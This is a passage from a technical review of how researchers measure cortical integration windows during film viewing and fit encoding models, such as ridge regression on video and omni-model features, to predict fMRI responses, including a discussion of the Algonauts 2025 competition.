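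Differences in comprehension are harder to rule out as an explanation. After the backward films, viewers' summaries of the plot were wrong and varied a great deal, so their brain responses may have varied because their interpretations did. In that case, an area that seems to have a long window might respond to what the viewer thinks is happening, whether the relevant information arrived 5 or 50 seconds ago. A cleaner test would use two coherent films with different earlier scenes but the same final scene. Both groups would understand what they saw, so if an area responded differently to the final scene, its response would depend on the earlier material.

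Scrambling a film into segments of about a second must often break up shots, and the extra cuts could also make visual areas respond alike in all viewers. *Influences of High-Level Features, Gaze, and Scene Transitions* (2016) treats abrupt scene changes as a possible source of reliable responses that have little to do with what the scenes contain. The Chaplin study reordered whole shots, so it added no cuts inside them.

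### Sorting voxels into short, medium and long

Researchers who use these windows in another study usually sort brain areas into a few groups by window length. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, Lee and Chen (2024) sorted voxels using recordings of 12 people watching an excerpt from *Dog Day Afternoon*. The excerpt had three versions: intact, coarsely scrambled in segments of 7.1 to 22.3 seconds, and finely scrambled in segments of 0.5 to 1.6 seconds. Lee and Chen counted a voxel as reliable in a version if its intersubject correlation was above 0.2. They classed its window as short if it was reliable in all three versions, medium if it was reliable in only the intact and coarse versions, and long if it was reliable in only the intact version.

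The table applies this rule to three invented voxels, with two other thresholds for comparison.

| Voxel | Intact | Coarse | Fine | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | short | short | short |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | short | medium | long |
| C | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 | long | long | long |

At Lee and Chen's threshold of 0.2, voxel B has a medium window, because 0.30 and 0.24 exceed the threshold but 0.18 does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 makes its window short, and raising it to 0.25 makes it long. If many voxels were like B, changing the threshold would move whole regions of the map from one group to another. Voxel C has a long window at all three thresholds, so its label is more reliable.

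A fixed threshold also introduces a bias. Voxels A and B both lose 20% of their correlation in the coarse version and 40% in the fine one. They get different labels at 0.20 only because A has a stronger signal. Auditory and visual areas tend to have higher intersubject correlations during films than frontal areas, so the threshold will tend to exaggerate the difference between their windows.

Lerner and colleagues also calculated an index that needs no threshold. They averaged the correlations for the intact story, paragraphs and sentences, then subtracted the average for words and the backward story. A similar index for the three voxels, the average of the intact and coarse scores minus the fine score, gives 0.18 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.16 for C. A's window now appears the longest because its signal is strong. Dividing the fine score by the intact score works better here, giving 0.6 for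 A and B and 0.1 for C, but this ratio is unstable when the intact score is close to zero.

Lee and Chen then gave each parcel the label that was most common among its voxels. A parcel with 40 medium, 35 long and 25 short voxels would count as medium, even though most of its voxels had other labels. About 69% of the voxels in the parcels with long windows belonged to the default mode network, a group of connected areas that includes much of the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex.

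A feature that supposedly lasts 20 seconds falls near the upper end of the coarse segments, so these labels can't distinguish it from one that lasts 10 seconds. The labels can still show whether the feature predicts areas that need a longer stretch of coherent film better than it predicts areas that respond to single moments.

### Other ways to measure a timescale

Scrambling requires several versions of a film, but most film datasets contain only the intact one. In 2017 Baldassano and colleagues introduced a method that needs only the intact version. It uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a noisy recording as a sequence of hidden states. During a film, the pattern of activity across an area's voxels often stays fairly steady and then changes quickly. The model divides the recording into a chosen number of these steady stretches, called events. Researchers try several numbers and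 keep the one for which patterns within the same event are most similar compared with patterns from different events. Dividing the length of the film by this number gives the area's average event duration.

*A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* (Cavanagh, Hunt and Kennerley, 2020) describes how event durations lengthen from sensory to higher areas, much as integration windows do. The pattern seems robust. *Developmental changes in story-evoked responses in the neocortex and hippocampus* (2022) found event structure in about 70 of 100 parcels, and the best event durations for children aged 5 to 8 correlated at 0.78 with those for the oldest group.

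But an event's duration is how long a pattern lasts, which can differ from an area's window, or how far back input still affects its response. If the camera stays on an empty safe for 15 seconds, an area that responds only to what is currently on screen could show a steady pattern for 15 seconds. The model's assumptions can also shorten the estimated duration. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* (2026) notes that standard hidden Markov models assume a geometric distribution of durations, meaning a state has the same chance of ending at every fMRI image. If states last 20 seconds on average and an image is taken every 1.49 seconds, that chance is about 7.5%, so roughly a third of states would end within five images, or 7.5 seconds. An area that holds one pattern for each long scene doesn't fit this assumption well.

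Another option is to calculate intersubject correlation separately for slow and fast fluctuations. Kauppi and colleagues describe how to do this by splitting each recording into frequency bands, and they apply the method to 12 viewers of the film *Crash*. An area in which viewers share only slow fluctuations might have a long window, or it might be responding to something that changes slowly in the film, such as the lighting between day and night scenes. At one image every 1.49 seconds, a scanner can't measure fluctuations with cycles shorter than about 3 seconds.

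An area's intrinsic timescale is how long its activity stays correlated with itself when no film is playing. Cavanagh and colleagues explain how researchers measure it in single neurons of macaques. The researchers count spikes in 50-millisecond bins while the animal looks at a fixed point for about a second before a task, then calculate how the correlation between two bins declines as the time between them grows. They fit an exponential curve, proportional to exp(−t/τ), to this decline, and τ is the timescale. Areas higher in the anatomical hierarchy have longer timescales on average. Since each recording lasts about a second, these timescales can support the order of areas but not integration windows of 12 or 36 seconds.

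Timescales also vary widely among neurons within one area. Even the anterior cingulate cortex, at the top of the hierarchy in one large comparison, contains many neurons with short timescales. A long window in a voxel therefore doesn't mean that all its neurons integrate over a long time.

Methods that use brief stimuli also give much shorter windows than scrambled films do. *Predicting neuronal dynamics with a delayed gain control model* (2019) found that windows lengthen by only about 30% from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the visual areas just beyond V3. The paper attributes the difference between its windows and the windows of ten seconds or more found with scrambled films to differences in both the brain areas studied and the methods used.

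For language, Chen and colleagues (2024) used encoding models with separate sets of features for different timescales. One set might change every few words and another over hundreds. If the slow set best predicts a voxel, researchers assign that voxel a long timescale. The story doesn't need to be scrambled, so people can follow it normally. This method shares a drawback with varying how much preceding film a video model receives. Slow features may predict a voxel better only because the BOLD signal is slow.

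### What a window might be

None of these measurements establishes what a window of 12 or 36 seconds is. One view, taken by Mecklenbrauck and Schubotz (2026), is that it is a range of time over which an area combines or separates input. They rank the parts of a film by duration, with scenes above shots. A second view is that an area accumulates information until an event ends and then starts again. A third is that an area responds to a kind of structure, such as a sentence or a plan, however long it takes. The three views lead to different predictions about how a window should change with the film.

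| Change to the film | Fixed duration | Reset at event boundaries | Sensitivity to structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play it at half speed | Stays the same in seconds | Roughly doubles | Roughly doubles |
| Start a new event 5 seconds ago | Stays the same | Shrinks to about 5 seconds | Depends on whether the new event continues the same structure |

Lerner and colleagues lean towards the third view, although they measured windows in seconds. They point out that a sentence remains easy to understand at a third of its normal speed. A 7.7-second sentence would then last about 23 seconds, and a fixed window of 8 seconds would contain only a third of it. They therefore expect windows to depend more on the amount of information in words, sentences and paragraphs than on time. The loss of reliability in scrambled films also suggests that structure matters more than duration, since an area that only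 averaged the last 30 seconds would have kept its reliability.

*The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech* (2015) scrambled a piece of music by measure, phrase and section, and classified voxels by the shortest of these units at which they responded reliably. But sections last longer than phrases, and phrases longer than measures, just as paragraphs last longer than sentences. Scrambling at several levels can't separate the effects of structure from those of duration when the two increase together.

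Carvalho and Kriegeskorte found that even the duration of a window is ambiguous. An area with a 36-second window might respond to a pattern that takes 36 seconds to unfold, or it might detect a much shorter pattern and keep responding for 36 seconds. In the burglary example, the first kind of area would respond to the whole sequence of phone call, break-in and empty safe, while the second would respond when the alarm sounds and stay active afterwards. A video feature that matched one kind of area would not necessarily match the other.

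The silent-film team reversed the responses to backward films in time and compared them with the responses to forward films. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte also noticed that the two sets matched less closely than the responses to two backward showings matched each other, even in the primary visual cortex, where responses to backward films were reliable. This could be because neurons prefer events in their natural order or because they simply add up evidence as it arrives.

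The main disagreement about resets is how often an area updates its context, or record of the past. *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales* (2021) contrasts two schemes. In one, areas at every level update their context with each new word, gradually replacing the old with the new. Chien and Honey had found that a model of this kind best explained how listeners' responses became aligned, quickly in areas with short windows and later in areas with long ones. The 2021 study favours the other scheme, in which areas update their context mainly when an event ends.

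Brain activity changes at the ends of events. Lee and Chen compared the pattern of activity in 17 people watching ten short films just before and just after event boundaries that other viewers had marked. In auditory areas, the change was larger at boundaries that more viewers had agreed on. Viewer agreement had a weaker effect in areas with long integration windows. But a new scene usually brings new sounds and pictures, so a sudden change of pattern doesn't show that an area has discarded what came before.

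A complete reset is an implausible account of how people follow films with several storylines. *Large-scale neural dynamics in a shared low-dimensional state space* (2023) used sitcom episodes that alternated between two stories, so viewers had to pick up each one again after an interruption. Just after a switch, a state with high activity in the default mode network occurred about half the time, more often than chance. If areas do reset, they must be able to recover earlier information from elsewhere, presumably from memory. As an extreme case, Carvalho and Kriegeskorte note that a person can picture a face they last saw years ago, but it would be odd to conclude that visual areas have an integration window of several years.

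An area's integration window may also change with experience. *Repeated Viewing of a Narrative Movie Changes Event Timescales in The Brain* (2025) showed people three 90-second clips from *The Grand Budapest Hotel* six times each. One clip was intact, one was scrambled in the same order every time, and one was scrambled in a new order each time. The researchers fitted hidden Markov models with 2 to 10 events per clip (average durations of 45 to 9 seconds) and found that event timescales changed with repetition, so an area's timescale during a first viewing may poorly predict its timescale during a later one.

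These views predict different results in the burglary example. If windows are durations, the phone call should affect a long-window area's response to the empty safe only if the call was recent enough. If windows reset, inserting an unrelated scene between the call and the safe should weaken that effect, even if the delay stays at 20 seconds. If an area is sensitive to plans, the call should still affect the response after the interruption, because the call and the empty safe are part of the same burglary.

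## Fitting a model that predicts brain activity from film features

To test whether the failing-plan feature predicts activity in a brain area with a long window, researchers have to turn the video model's internal activity into a predicted BOLD signal and compare it with a recording. They choose which layers to read, how much delay to allow and how flexible to make the regression. These choices affect the prediction score and how much of it researchers can credit to the video model.

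### The recordings

The main fMRI recordings of film watching come from the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling (CNeuroMod) in Montréal, which scans a few people for many hours each. The Algonauts 2025 competition used recordings of four participants, who each watched nearly 80 hours of film. Gifford and colleagues released the recordings for 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* (seasons 1 to 6) and for 10 hours of *The Bourne Supremacy*, *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Hidden Figures* and the nature documentary *Life*. They withheld the recordings for season 7 of *Friends* (10 hours) and for six other films (2 hours) to test competition entries.

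The scanner recorded voxels 2 millimetres across, and a custom-milled head case kept each participant's head still (He, Rosenberg and Leong, 2025, *A Multimodal Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Cross-Subject Prediction of Brain Responses*). The competition release contains only the average signal in each of 1,000 parcels of the cortex. If a patch of cortex responded to failing plans but filled only a tenth of its parcel, averaging could remove most of its signal.

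One brain image every 1.49 seconds over the 65 hours of released film gives about 157,000 images per person. That is enough to fit a separate encoding model to each participant, so each participant replicates the whole study, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in their 2025 tutorial. But four people are too few to show how common a result is in the population.

### From layer activity to columns of numbers

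Researchers first run the film through the video model and save the vectors from chosen layers. The model produces many vectors for each fMRI image. A model with one audio token per 160 milliseconds produces about nine for the soundtrack alone. Researchers usually average all the vectors that fall within one TR.

Averaging the vectors for all patches of the picture discards information about position. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) did this to keep the data manageable, and they expected it to worsen predictions in early visual areas, which are sensitive to position.

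The amount of film the model receives also limits what its vectors can contain. TRIBE's video network received only the preceding 4 seconds for each vector. *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Omni the preceding 20 seconds. A vector computed from 4 seconds of video can't show whether a model retains information about a failed plan for 20 seconds.

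The vectors are still very long, so most teams shorten them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions, or components, along which the vectors vary most. Zhang and colleagues took four layers from each omni model, reduced each layer to 512 numbers and joined the results, which gave 2,048 numbers per image. The best number of components differs between networks. *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (Scholz, Bagga and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was 100 for a video network and 2,000 for a speech network.

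PCA is risky when the claim concerns one feature. It keeps the directions that vary most, whether or not they matter to the brain. A feature that is active in only a few scenes adds little variance, so PCA could drop the failing-plan feature almost entirely. A single number that varies a lot can also dominate the components. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni only sound or only text, one number in its pooled vectors accounted for 90% to 96% of the variance in three of the four layers. They warn that this can only have lowered the scores for those inputs. To test one feature, it is safer to keep it as a separate column and apply PCA only to the rest.

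### Allowing for the delay

Because the BOLD signal is delayed, the regression needs to look at earlier film. The standard method is to copy every feature several times and shift each copy by a different delay. With delays of one to five images, the copies cover 1.49 to 7.45 seconds. The predicted signal in a voxel at image t is then

ŷ(t) = Σ b(j, d) × x(j, t − d), summed over all features j and delays d = 1, …, 5

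Here x(j, t − d) is feature j's activity d images earlier, and b(j, d) is the weight for that feature at that delay. Suppose the weights for one feature are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 at delays of one to five images. If the feature is active for a single image, the predicted signal rises to 0.8 three images later, after about 4.5 seconds, and falls to 0.2 by the fifth. Each voxel has its own weights, so the shape of the modeled BOLD response can differ between voxels.

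Adding delays multiplies the number of weights to fit. With five delays, 2,048 features become 10,240 columns. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* used 1,705 features for a film's content and 6,555 for its motion, also with five delays, which makes 41,300 weights per voxel.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of omni models by using one fixed lag of two images. Another option is to blur the features or predictions with a standard curve for the BOLD response. Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025) tried blurring their predictions in *VIBE*, but it reduced their scores.

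Longer delays can raise the score. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues passed each feature through a learned filter, a weighted sum over neighbouring images. On season 6 of *Friends*, the score was 0.200 without a filter, 0.282 with a filter of nine images (13 seconds) and 0.304 with one of 45 images (67 seconds). The BOLD response is much shorter than 67 seconds, so they suggest that combining features over a long context helps prediction.

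This improvement is a problem for testing a claim about how long a model retains information. A 67-second filter can spread a feature that lasts three seconds over a whole minute. The feature could then predict a brain area with a long window even though the video model had lost the information almost immediately. Five delays cause much less spreading because they extend a feature's influence by only 7.5 seconds.

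### Ridge regression and its penalty

With thousands of correlated columns, ordinary least squares gives unstable weights. A small change in the recording can produce very different weights, and the predictions often fail on new film. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights:

b* = argmin ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

In this formula, y is the recorded signal in one voxel or parcel, X is the table of delayed features with one row per image, and b is the list of weights. The first term is the squared prediction error and the second is the penalty, whose strength is λ. The solution is

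b* = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The expensive part, the matrix inversion, does not involve y, so a computer can do it once and reuse the result for all 100,000 voxels. This makes ridge regression much faster than most alternatives at this scale, according to Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*.

If λ is too low, the weights fit noise in the training data, and if it is too high, they shrink so far that useful features contribute too little. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the regression on part of the training film with many values of λ, measure the error on the rest, and repeat this with different parts left out. They then refit on all the training film with the value that gave the lowest error.

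Cross-validation should hold out whole scanning runs. Successive brain images resemble each other, so a regression trained on the images just before and after a test image can predict that image too easily. Splitting a run between the training data and the final test data would inflate the final prediction score.

### The prediction score and the noise ceiling

The final test uses film that played no part in fitting the weights or choosing λ. The prediction score for a parcel is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and recorded signals:

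r = Σ (y(t) − ȳ)(ŷ(t) − m) / √[Σ (y(t) − ȳ)² × Σ (ŷ(t) − m)²], with each sum over all images t

Here ȳ and m are the averages of the recorded and predicted signals. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a prediction with the right shape but half the right size still scores 1. For the competition's final ranking, Gifford and colleagues averaged r over parcels, then films, then participants.

A score can be statistically significant and still very small. Ten hours of film watching produce about 24,000 fMRI images, so a correlation of 0.05 could easily pass a significance test, although it corresponds to only 0.25% of the variance.

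Even a perfect encoding model can't reach a correlation of 1, because part of every recording is noise. Researchers estimate the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling, by showing the same film to the same person twice. If the correlation between the two recordings is ρ, the noise ceiling for predicting one of them is √ρ. Averaging the two recordings cancels some of the noise and raises the ceiling to √(2ρ / (1 + ρ)). Researchers divide the model's correlation by the ceiling to get a normalised score.

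Suppose the two recordings of a parcel correlate at 0.25 and the encoding model scores 0.30.

| Target of the prediction | Noise ceiling | Normalised score | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recording | 0.50 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Average of both recordings | 0.63 | 0.47 | 23% |

Normalising a score from single recordings by the ceiling for averaged recordings would therefore make the encoding model look worse than it is. The last column is the square of the normalised score, and researchers sometimes confuse the two. d'Ascoli and colleagues report an average normalised score of 0.54 for TRIBE and describe it as 54% of the explainable variance, but the share is closer to 29%, because the square of 0.54 is about 0.29.

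In CNeuroMod's film data, the noise ceiling is calculated from *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, the two films every participant watched twice. *State of Mind* (2026) relies on the same repeats. The calculation assumes that people respond the same way both times, which is doubtful for stories. On a second viewing of *Hidden Figures*, people already know which plans will fail. If a brain area responded mainly to the surprise of a plan failing, its response would shrink the second time, and the difference would be counted as noise. The ceiling would then be too low in the areas that matter for the failing-plan claim.

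Averaging responses across people also reduces noise. The seven omni models that Zhang and colleagues compared scored between 0.337 and 0.381 when predicting the average response of the four participants. These scores are not comparable with those from the Algonauts competition, which tests predictions for each person separately.

### What the weights mean

The 2025 tutorial by Dupré la Tour and colleagues describes a voxel's weights as its tuning, the combination of features that would drive it most strongly. This interpretation is reasonable if the features are uncorrelated, but in films they rarely are. A large weight on a feature therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the voxel responds to whatever the feature represents.

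Suppose a voxel responds only to tense music, and a tense-music feature correlates at 0.9 with the failing-plan feature. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and there are n images. The table shows the weights that ridge regression would give on average, ignoring delays. The last column is the correlation between the prediction and the voxel's noise-free signal.

| Regression | Weight on music | Weight on failing plan | Correlation |
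|---|---|---|---|
| Failing plan only, λ = 0.1n | none | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Both features, λ = 0.1n | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Both features, λ = n | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Both features, λ = 0.1n for music and 10n for failing plan | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The failing-plan feature alone predicts this voxel very well, although the voxel has nothing to do with plans. Adding the music feature improves the prediction, but the failing-plan feature still gets a weight of 0.23. The weights also depend heavily on the penalty. A stronger penalty makes them nearly equal but hardly changes the prediction correlation.

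The last row is an example of banded ridge regression, which gives each group of features its own penalty:

b* = argmin ‖y − Σ X(i)b(i)‖² + Σ λ(i)‖b(i)‖², summed over all groups i

Cross-validation sets all the penalties together. If a group of features adds nothing to the prediction, a large penalty on it doesn't hurt accuracy and often reduces noise, so its weights end up close to zero. The penalties can differ from voxel to voxel.

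Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) report that features for the objects and actions in a film predicted activity in early visual areas, but received almost no weight there in a banded regression that also included motion features. Without that regression, the prediction might suggest that early visual areas represent meaning. The same regression gave motion features almost no weight in areas that respond to meaning.

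One study fitted models with 22 groups of features to fMRI recordings of one person watching short films. It measured how many groups each voxel effectively used as exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i)), where p(i) is group i's share of the explained variance. This number is 3 if three groups contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. For most of the well-predicted voxels, it was between 2.4 and 10.3 with ordinary ridge regression and between 1.0 and 3.7 with banded ridge regression. Banded ridge regression also predicted brain activity better.

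*The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening* notes that separate penalties also prevent differences between groups from biasing the weights. But they can't separate two identical groups, because either group alone predicts as well as both together. The outcome then depends on details such as where the search for the penalties began. Banded ridge regression also compares only the features that researchers include. If they leave out music, the failing-plan feature will get credit for the music's effects.

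The sign of a weight can also mislead. Suppose u and v are two uncorrelated film properties with equal variance, and a voxel's response follows v. One feature measures u − v and another measures −u + 2v. Their sum is v, so the best weights are both +1. The first feature is negatively correlated with the voxel's response, but it gets a positive weight because adding it cancels the u in the second feature.

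The Algonauts entries contain a larger example of overlap. In the encoder by Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni was the best of five networks on its own, scoring 0.276 on season 6 of *Friends*. All five together scored 0.304, and removing Qwen2.5-Omni lowered this only to 0.301. In the encoder by Schad and colleagues, one layer of a smaller Qwen2.5-Omni scored about 0.26 alone on season 7 but added almost nothing to the other features. A network's features can therefore predict brain activity even when removing them barely lowers the score. Variance partitioning, which compares regressions with and without each group of features, can measure this overlap when there are only a few groups.

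### The Algonauts 2025 competition

More than 260 teams entered the competition, which had two rounds. In the first, they had six months to submit predictions for season 7 of *Friends*, which closely resembles the training data. In the second, they had a week to predict responses to six films they had not known about in advance, including *Pulp Fiction*, the animated film *Princess Mononoke* and a silent Charlie Chaplin film. Only the second round decided the winner. Gifford and colleagues' baseline, a linear encoding model with visual, audio and language features, scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the other films.

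| Entry | Score on new films | How it combined features | Models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 0.2146 | Transformer | 1,000 |
| VIBE | 0.2096 | Two transformers | 20 |
| SDA | 0.2094 | Recurrent networks | 100 |
| MedARC | 0.2085 | Linear filters and weights | 5 per parcel, from 49 |

TRIBE takes vectors from three networks: Llama 3.2 for the transcript, Wav2Vec-BERT for sound and V-JEPA 2 for video. It samples them twice a second, compresses each to 1,024 numbers and joins them. An eight-layer transformer then combines information across time, and a final layer with separate weights for each participant predicts activity in the 1,000 parcels. During training, d'Ascoli and colleagues randomly removed one or two of the inputs so that TRIBE would still work for a silent film. They trained 1,000 versions and averaged their predictions, giving more weight in each parcel to the versions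 that predicted that parcel best on validation film.

TRIBE scored 0.3195 on season 7 of *Friends* but only 0.2146 on the new films, where its scores ranged from 0.260 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.169 for the Chaplin film. VIBE scored slightly higher on *Friends*, at 0.3198. Its designers gave the language model the whole transcript of each clip and let one of their transformers use future moments of the film, which raised the score by about 0.002. They suggest this helped because viewers predict what is coming. But successive moments of a film resemble each other, so future frames could help just by making the description of the present less noisy.

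MedARC, the team of Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, finished only 0.006 behind TRIBE with no nonlinear step after feature extraction. One of its encoders scored 0.203 before any averaging. Scotti and Tripathy compared the winning entries and concluded that architecture mattered little and that the method of averaging decided the ranking. The scores support this. After the deadline, MedARC reached 0.2117 by averaging 20 models per parcel, and VIBE reached 0.2125 after corrections to its code. Either score would have earned second place. *MultiFlow* (2026), which introduces a newer encoder, sensibly reports scores for single and averaged models separately.

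The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. On 10 November 2026, Zhang and colleagues led its 27 entries with a mean score of 0.255 on the six new films, and the second entry scored 0.253. They fitted ridge regressions to features from at least eleven models, most of them omni models, and combined the predictions in several stages. The final stage used 24 coefficients, one for each combination of participant and film.

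Leaderboard scores from earlier submissions informed those coefficients, so Zhang and colleagues describe the result as adaptive and not as an untouched test of generalisation. It is unclear how much of the 0.04 improvement over TRIBE came from this tuning. In 2025, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues had noticed a simpler version of the method. They could have raised their score from 0.2085 to 0.2105 by picking the best of their past predictions for each film.

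### Linear and nonlinear readouts

A readout is the part of an encoding model that turns features into predicted brain activity. d'Ascoli and colleagues argue for a nonlinear readout because a linear one assumes that a weighted sum can translate the network's representation into the brain's, which they consider unlikely. They also argue that multimodal models may combine sight, sound and speech differently from people, so the encoding model should learn how to combine them from the brain recordings. Both are good arguments if the aim is to predict brain activity as well as possible.

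The second argument is a reason to avoid a nonlinear readout when checking a claim about a video model. An encoder that learns a nonlinear combination of features from brain data, as TRIBE does, could predict activity in an area that responds to failing plans even if no feature in the video model represents a failing plan. Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) use pixels to make the same point. The pixels of a picture determine what it shows, so a sufficiently flexible readout could use them to predict activity in areas that respond to meaning. A linear readout can do this only if the features already represent meaning explicitly.

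Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this concern in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*. They predicted responses to films from either raw pixels or V-JEPA 2 features. In Human Connectome Project recordings, switching from pixels to V-JEPA 2 features raised ridge regression's score by 35%, but raised the score of TRIBE v2, a later nonlinear encoder, by only 13%. A likely reason is that the nonlinear encoder could extract more from the pixels by itself. The comparison is rough because the two feature sets also differed in size.

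It is less clear how much predictive accuracy a linear readout loses. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the transformer from TRIBE, its score fell from 0.31 to 0.23. But the transformer also combines information across time, so removing it does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Adding a temporal filter to MedARC's linear encoder raised its score from 0.200 to 0.304. The two teams tested on different parts of the data, but the comparison suggests that much of the transformer's benefit may come from combining information across time.

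Zhao and colleagues compared readouts more directly by giving them the same features. A nonlinear encoder called MIRAGE differed from ridge regression by only about 1% on the Human Connectome Project films, but clearly outperformed it on the CNeuroMod recordings and on a set of three-second videos. They tested on people whose data they had not used for fitting, but these people watched mostly the same films as the training group, so the results don't show which readout generalises better to new films.

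Some encoders also receive the viewer's own recent brain activity. In the same study, ridge regression given only the last eight fMRI images predicted the next four nearly as well as a version that also had film features. This is because the BOLD signal changes slowly, so its recent values predict its next ones well. A high score from such an encoder is therefore poor evidence about a video model's features.

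Training the video network itself on brain data makes its features partly reflect the brain recordings, so a higher score after this training is not evidence about the original network. For example, Scholz and colleagues adjusted a video network to predict one participant's recordings, which raised its score on season 6 of *Friends* from 0.161 to 0.178.

The fairest test of the failing-plan claim is a linear readout of one unaltered omni model, with a few short delays and separate penalties for the feature and its likely confounds, such as music. A nonlinear encoder is a useful comparison, and Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating the features separately from the readout. If the nonlinear encoder predicts an area well and the linear one does not, the input contains information relevant to that area, but the video model may not represent it in a form that can be recovered with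 a weighted sum.

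## Working out which modality carries the prediction

Suppose a linear readout of an omni model predicts activity in a brain area well, and the developers claim that the model fuses sight, sound and speech. The prediction score alone doesn't support this claim, because the soundtrack might account for all of it. "Fuses" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the model's vectors contain information from every modality, or it could mean that they contain information that arises only when the model processes the inputs together, such as whether the voice shouting "police" belongs to the man who has just bought the forged painting.

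Researchers test these claims by comparing regressions with and without one modality's features, by subtracting one modality from the joint features, or by running the model again with an input missing.

### Nested regressions

Variance partitioning fits several regressions to the same voxel. One uses only video features, one uses only audio features, and one uses both. The first two are nested in the third, which contains all their columns. For each regression, researchers calculate R², the share of the voxel's variance that it predicts on held-out film. Suppose R² is 0.10 for video, 0.08 for audio and 0.14 for both. Then

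unique to video = R²(both) − R²(audio) = 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06

unique to audio = R²(both) − R²(video) = 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04

shared = R²(video) + R²(audio) − R²(both) = 0.10 + 0.08 − 0.14 = 0.04

The three parts add up to 0.14. The shared part is variance that either set of features could predict. It depends on the film as much as on the brain, because a film's sounds and pictures usually match. A video R² above zero therefore does not show that the voxel responds to what the viewer sees.

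The variance unique to each modality is better evidence, but it can still reflect something that the other modality's features missed. If speech is added as a third set of features, researchers need seven regressions, one for every combination of sets, and the explained variance divides into seven parts.

The arithmetic works for variance but not for correlations, which most film studies report. Applying the same formulas to the correlations in the example, which are about 0.32, 0.28 and 0.37, would make about 60% of the total look shared, when the true share is 29%. The estimated parts can also be negative. If the regression with both sets had explained only 0.09 of the variance on new film, the part unique to audio would be −0.01, most likely because the regression overfit with the extra columns. Banded ridge regression reduces this risk.

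### Why a gain from both modalities need not mean interaction

In the example, the two sets of features together predict the voxel's response better than either does alone. This would happen even if nothing in the voxel or the model combined sight with sound, for instance if some of the voxel's neurons responded to faces and others to voices.

Suppose a face is on screen half the time and a voice is audible half the time, independently of each other. One voxel's response is the sum of a response to the face and a response to the voice. Another voxel responds only when both are present. The table shows the R² each regression would reach without noise.

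| Voxel | Face only | Voice only | Face and voice | Face, voice and their product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Responds only to both together | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Face and voice together predict both voxels better than either does alone. The interaction is visible only in the last column, where including the product of face and voice improves the prediction for the second voxel but not the first. Even for the second voxel, the sum of the two features captures two thirds of the variance. If the film could explain only 20% of the variance in a real recording of that voxel, the interaction would account for about 7% of the total, which is easy to miss.

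A linear readout can weight and add its columns but can't multiply them. If the columns come from separate picture and sound networks, the readout can't use the product of picture and sound features, though an omni model might compute something like it. So the most useful test of fusion is the one described earlier, which compares vectors from a joint run with concatenated vectors from separate runs. Zhang and colleagues cite a result of this kind from work on the MIRAGE encoder, in which features from inside one joint model outperformed concatenated features in the Qwen-Omni models tested.

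Such a result favours interaction but does not prove it, because a model that usually receives sound with pictures may behave oddly when it gets only one of them. Its vectors from the separate runs would then be worse for a reason unrelated to fusion.

### Subtracting one modality from the joint features

The second method starts from the joint features, J, and removes whatever a single-modality network can account for. To remove video, researchers fit a regression that predicts J from the video network's features V, then keep only the error:

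J̃ = J − VW

Here W contains the regression weights. The next step is to fit an encoding model to J̃ and see how much of the prediction score remains. With unlimited data and no penalty, J̃ is uncorrelated with V, and its R² equals the amount J adds to the R² of V alone. If J contained the video and audio features from the earlier example, removing video would leave an R² of 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04, the part unique to audio.

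The two methods can disagree on real data. A ridge penalty leaves some of the video features behind, and so does the delay of the BOLD signal. If researchers remove only the video features from the same moment, the remainder can still correlate with video features from one fMRI image earlier or later, and an encoding model with several delays can use that correlation to predict the response.

In *Multi-modal Brain Encoding Models for Multi-modal Stimuli*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) applied this method to recordings of six CNeuroMod participants. They fitted encoding models to *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street* and tested them on the nature documentary *Life*. They compared two multimodal models, ImageBind and TVLT, with each other and with three networks for pictures or video and two for sound. ImageBind has a separate encoder for each modality and learned to place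 matching pictures and sounds close together. TVLT processes video and sound in a single encoder.

Across the whole brain, ImageBind's features predicted activity better than those of both the video networks and the sound networks, while TVLT's features did better than only those of the sound networks. Removing the video networks' features from ImageBind's lowered its prediction score by 40% to 50% in visual regions and by less in the angular gyrus, a language-related region near the temporoparietal junction. Removing the sound networks' features did not lower the score. For TVLT, removing either set of features caused a small drop.

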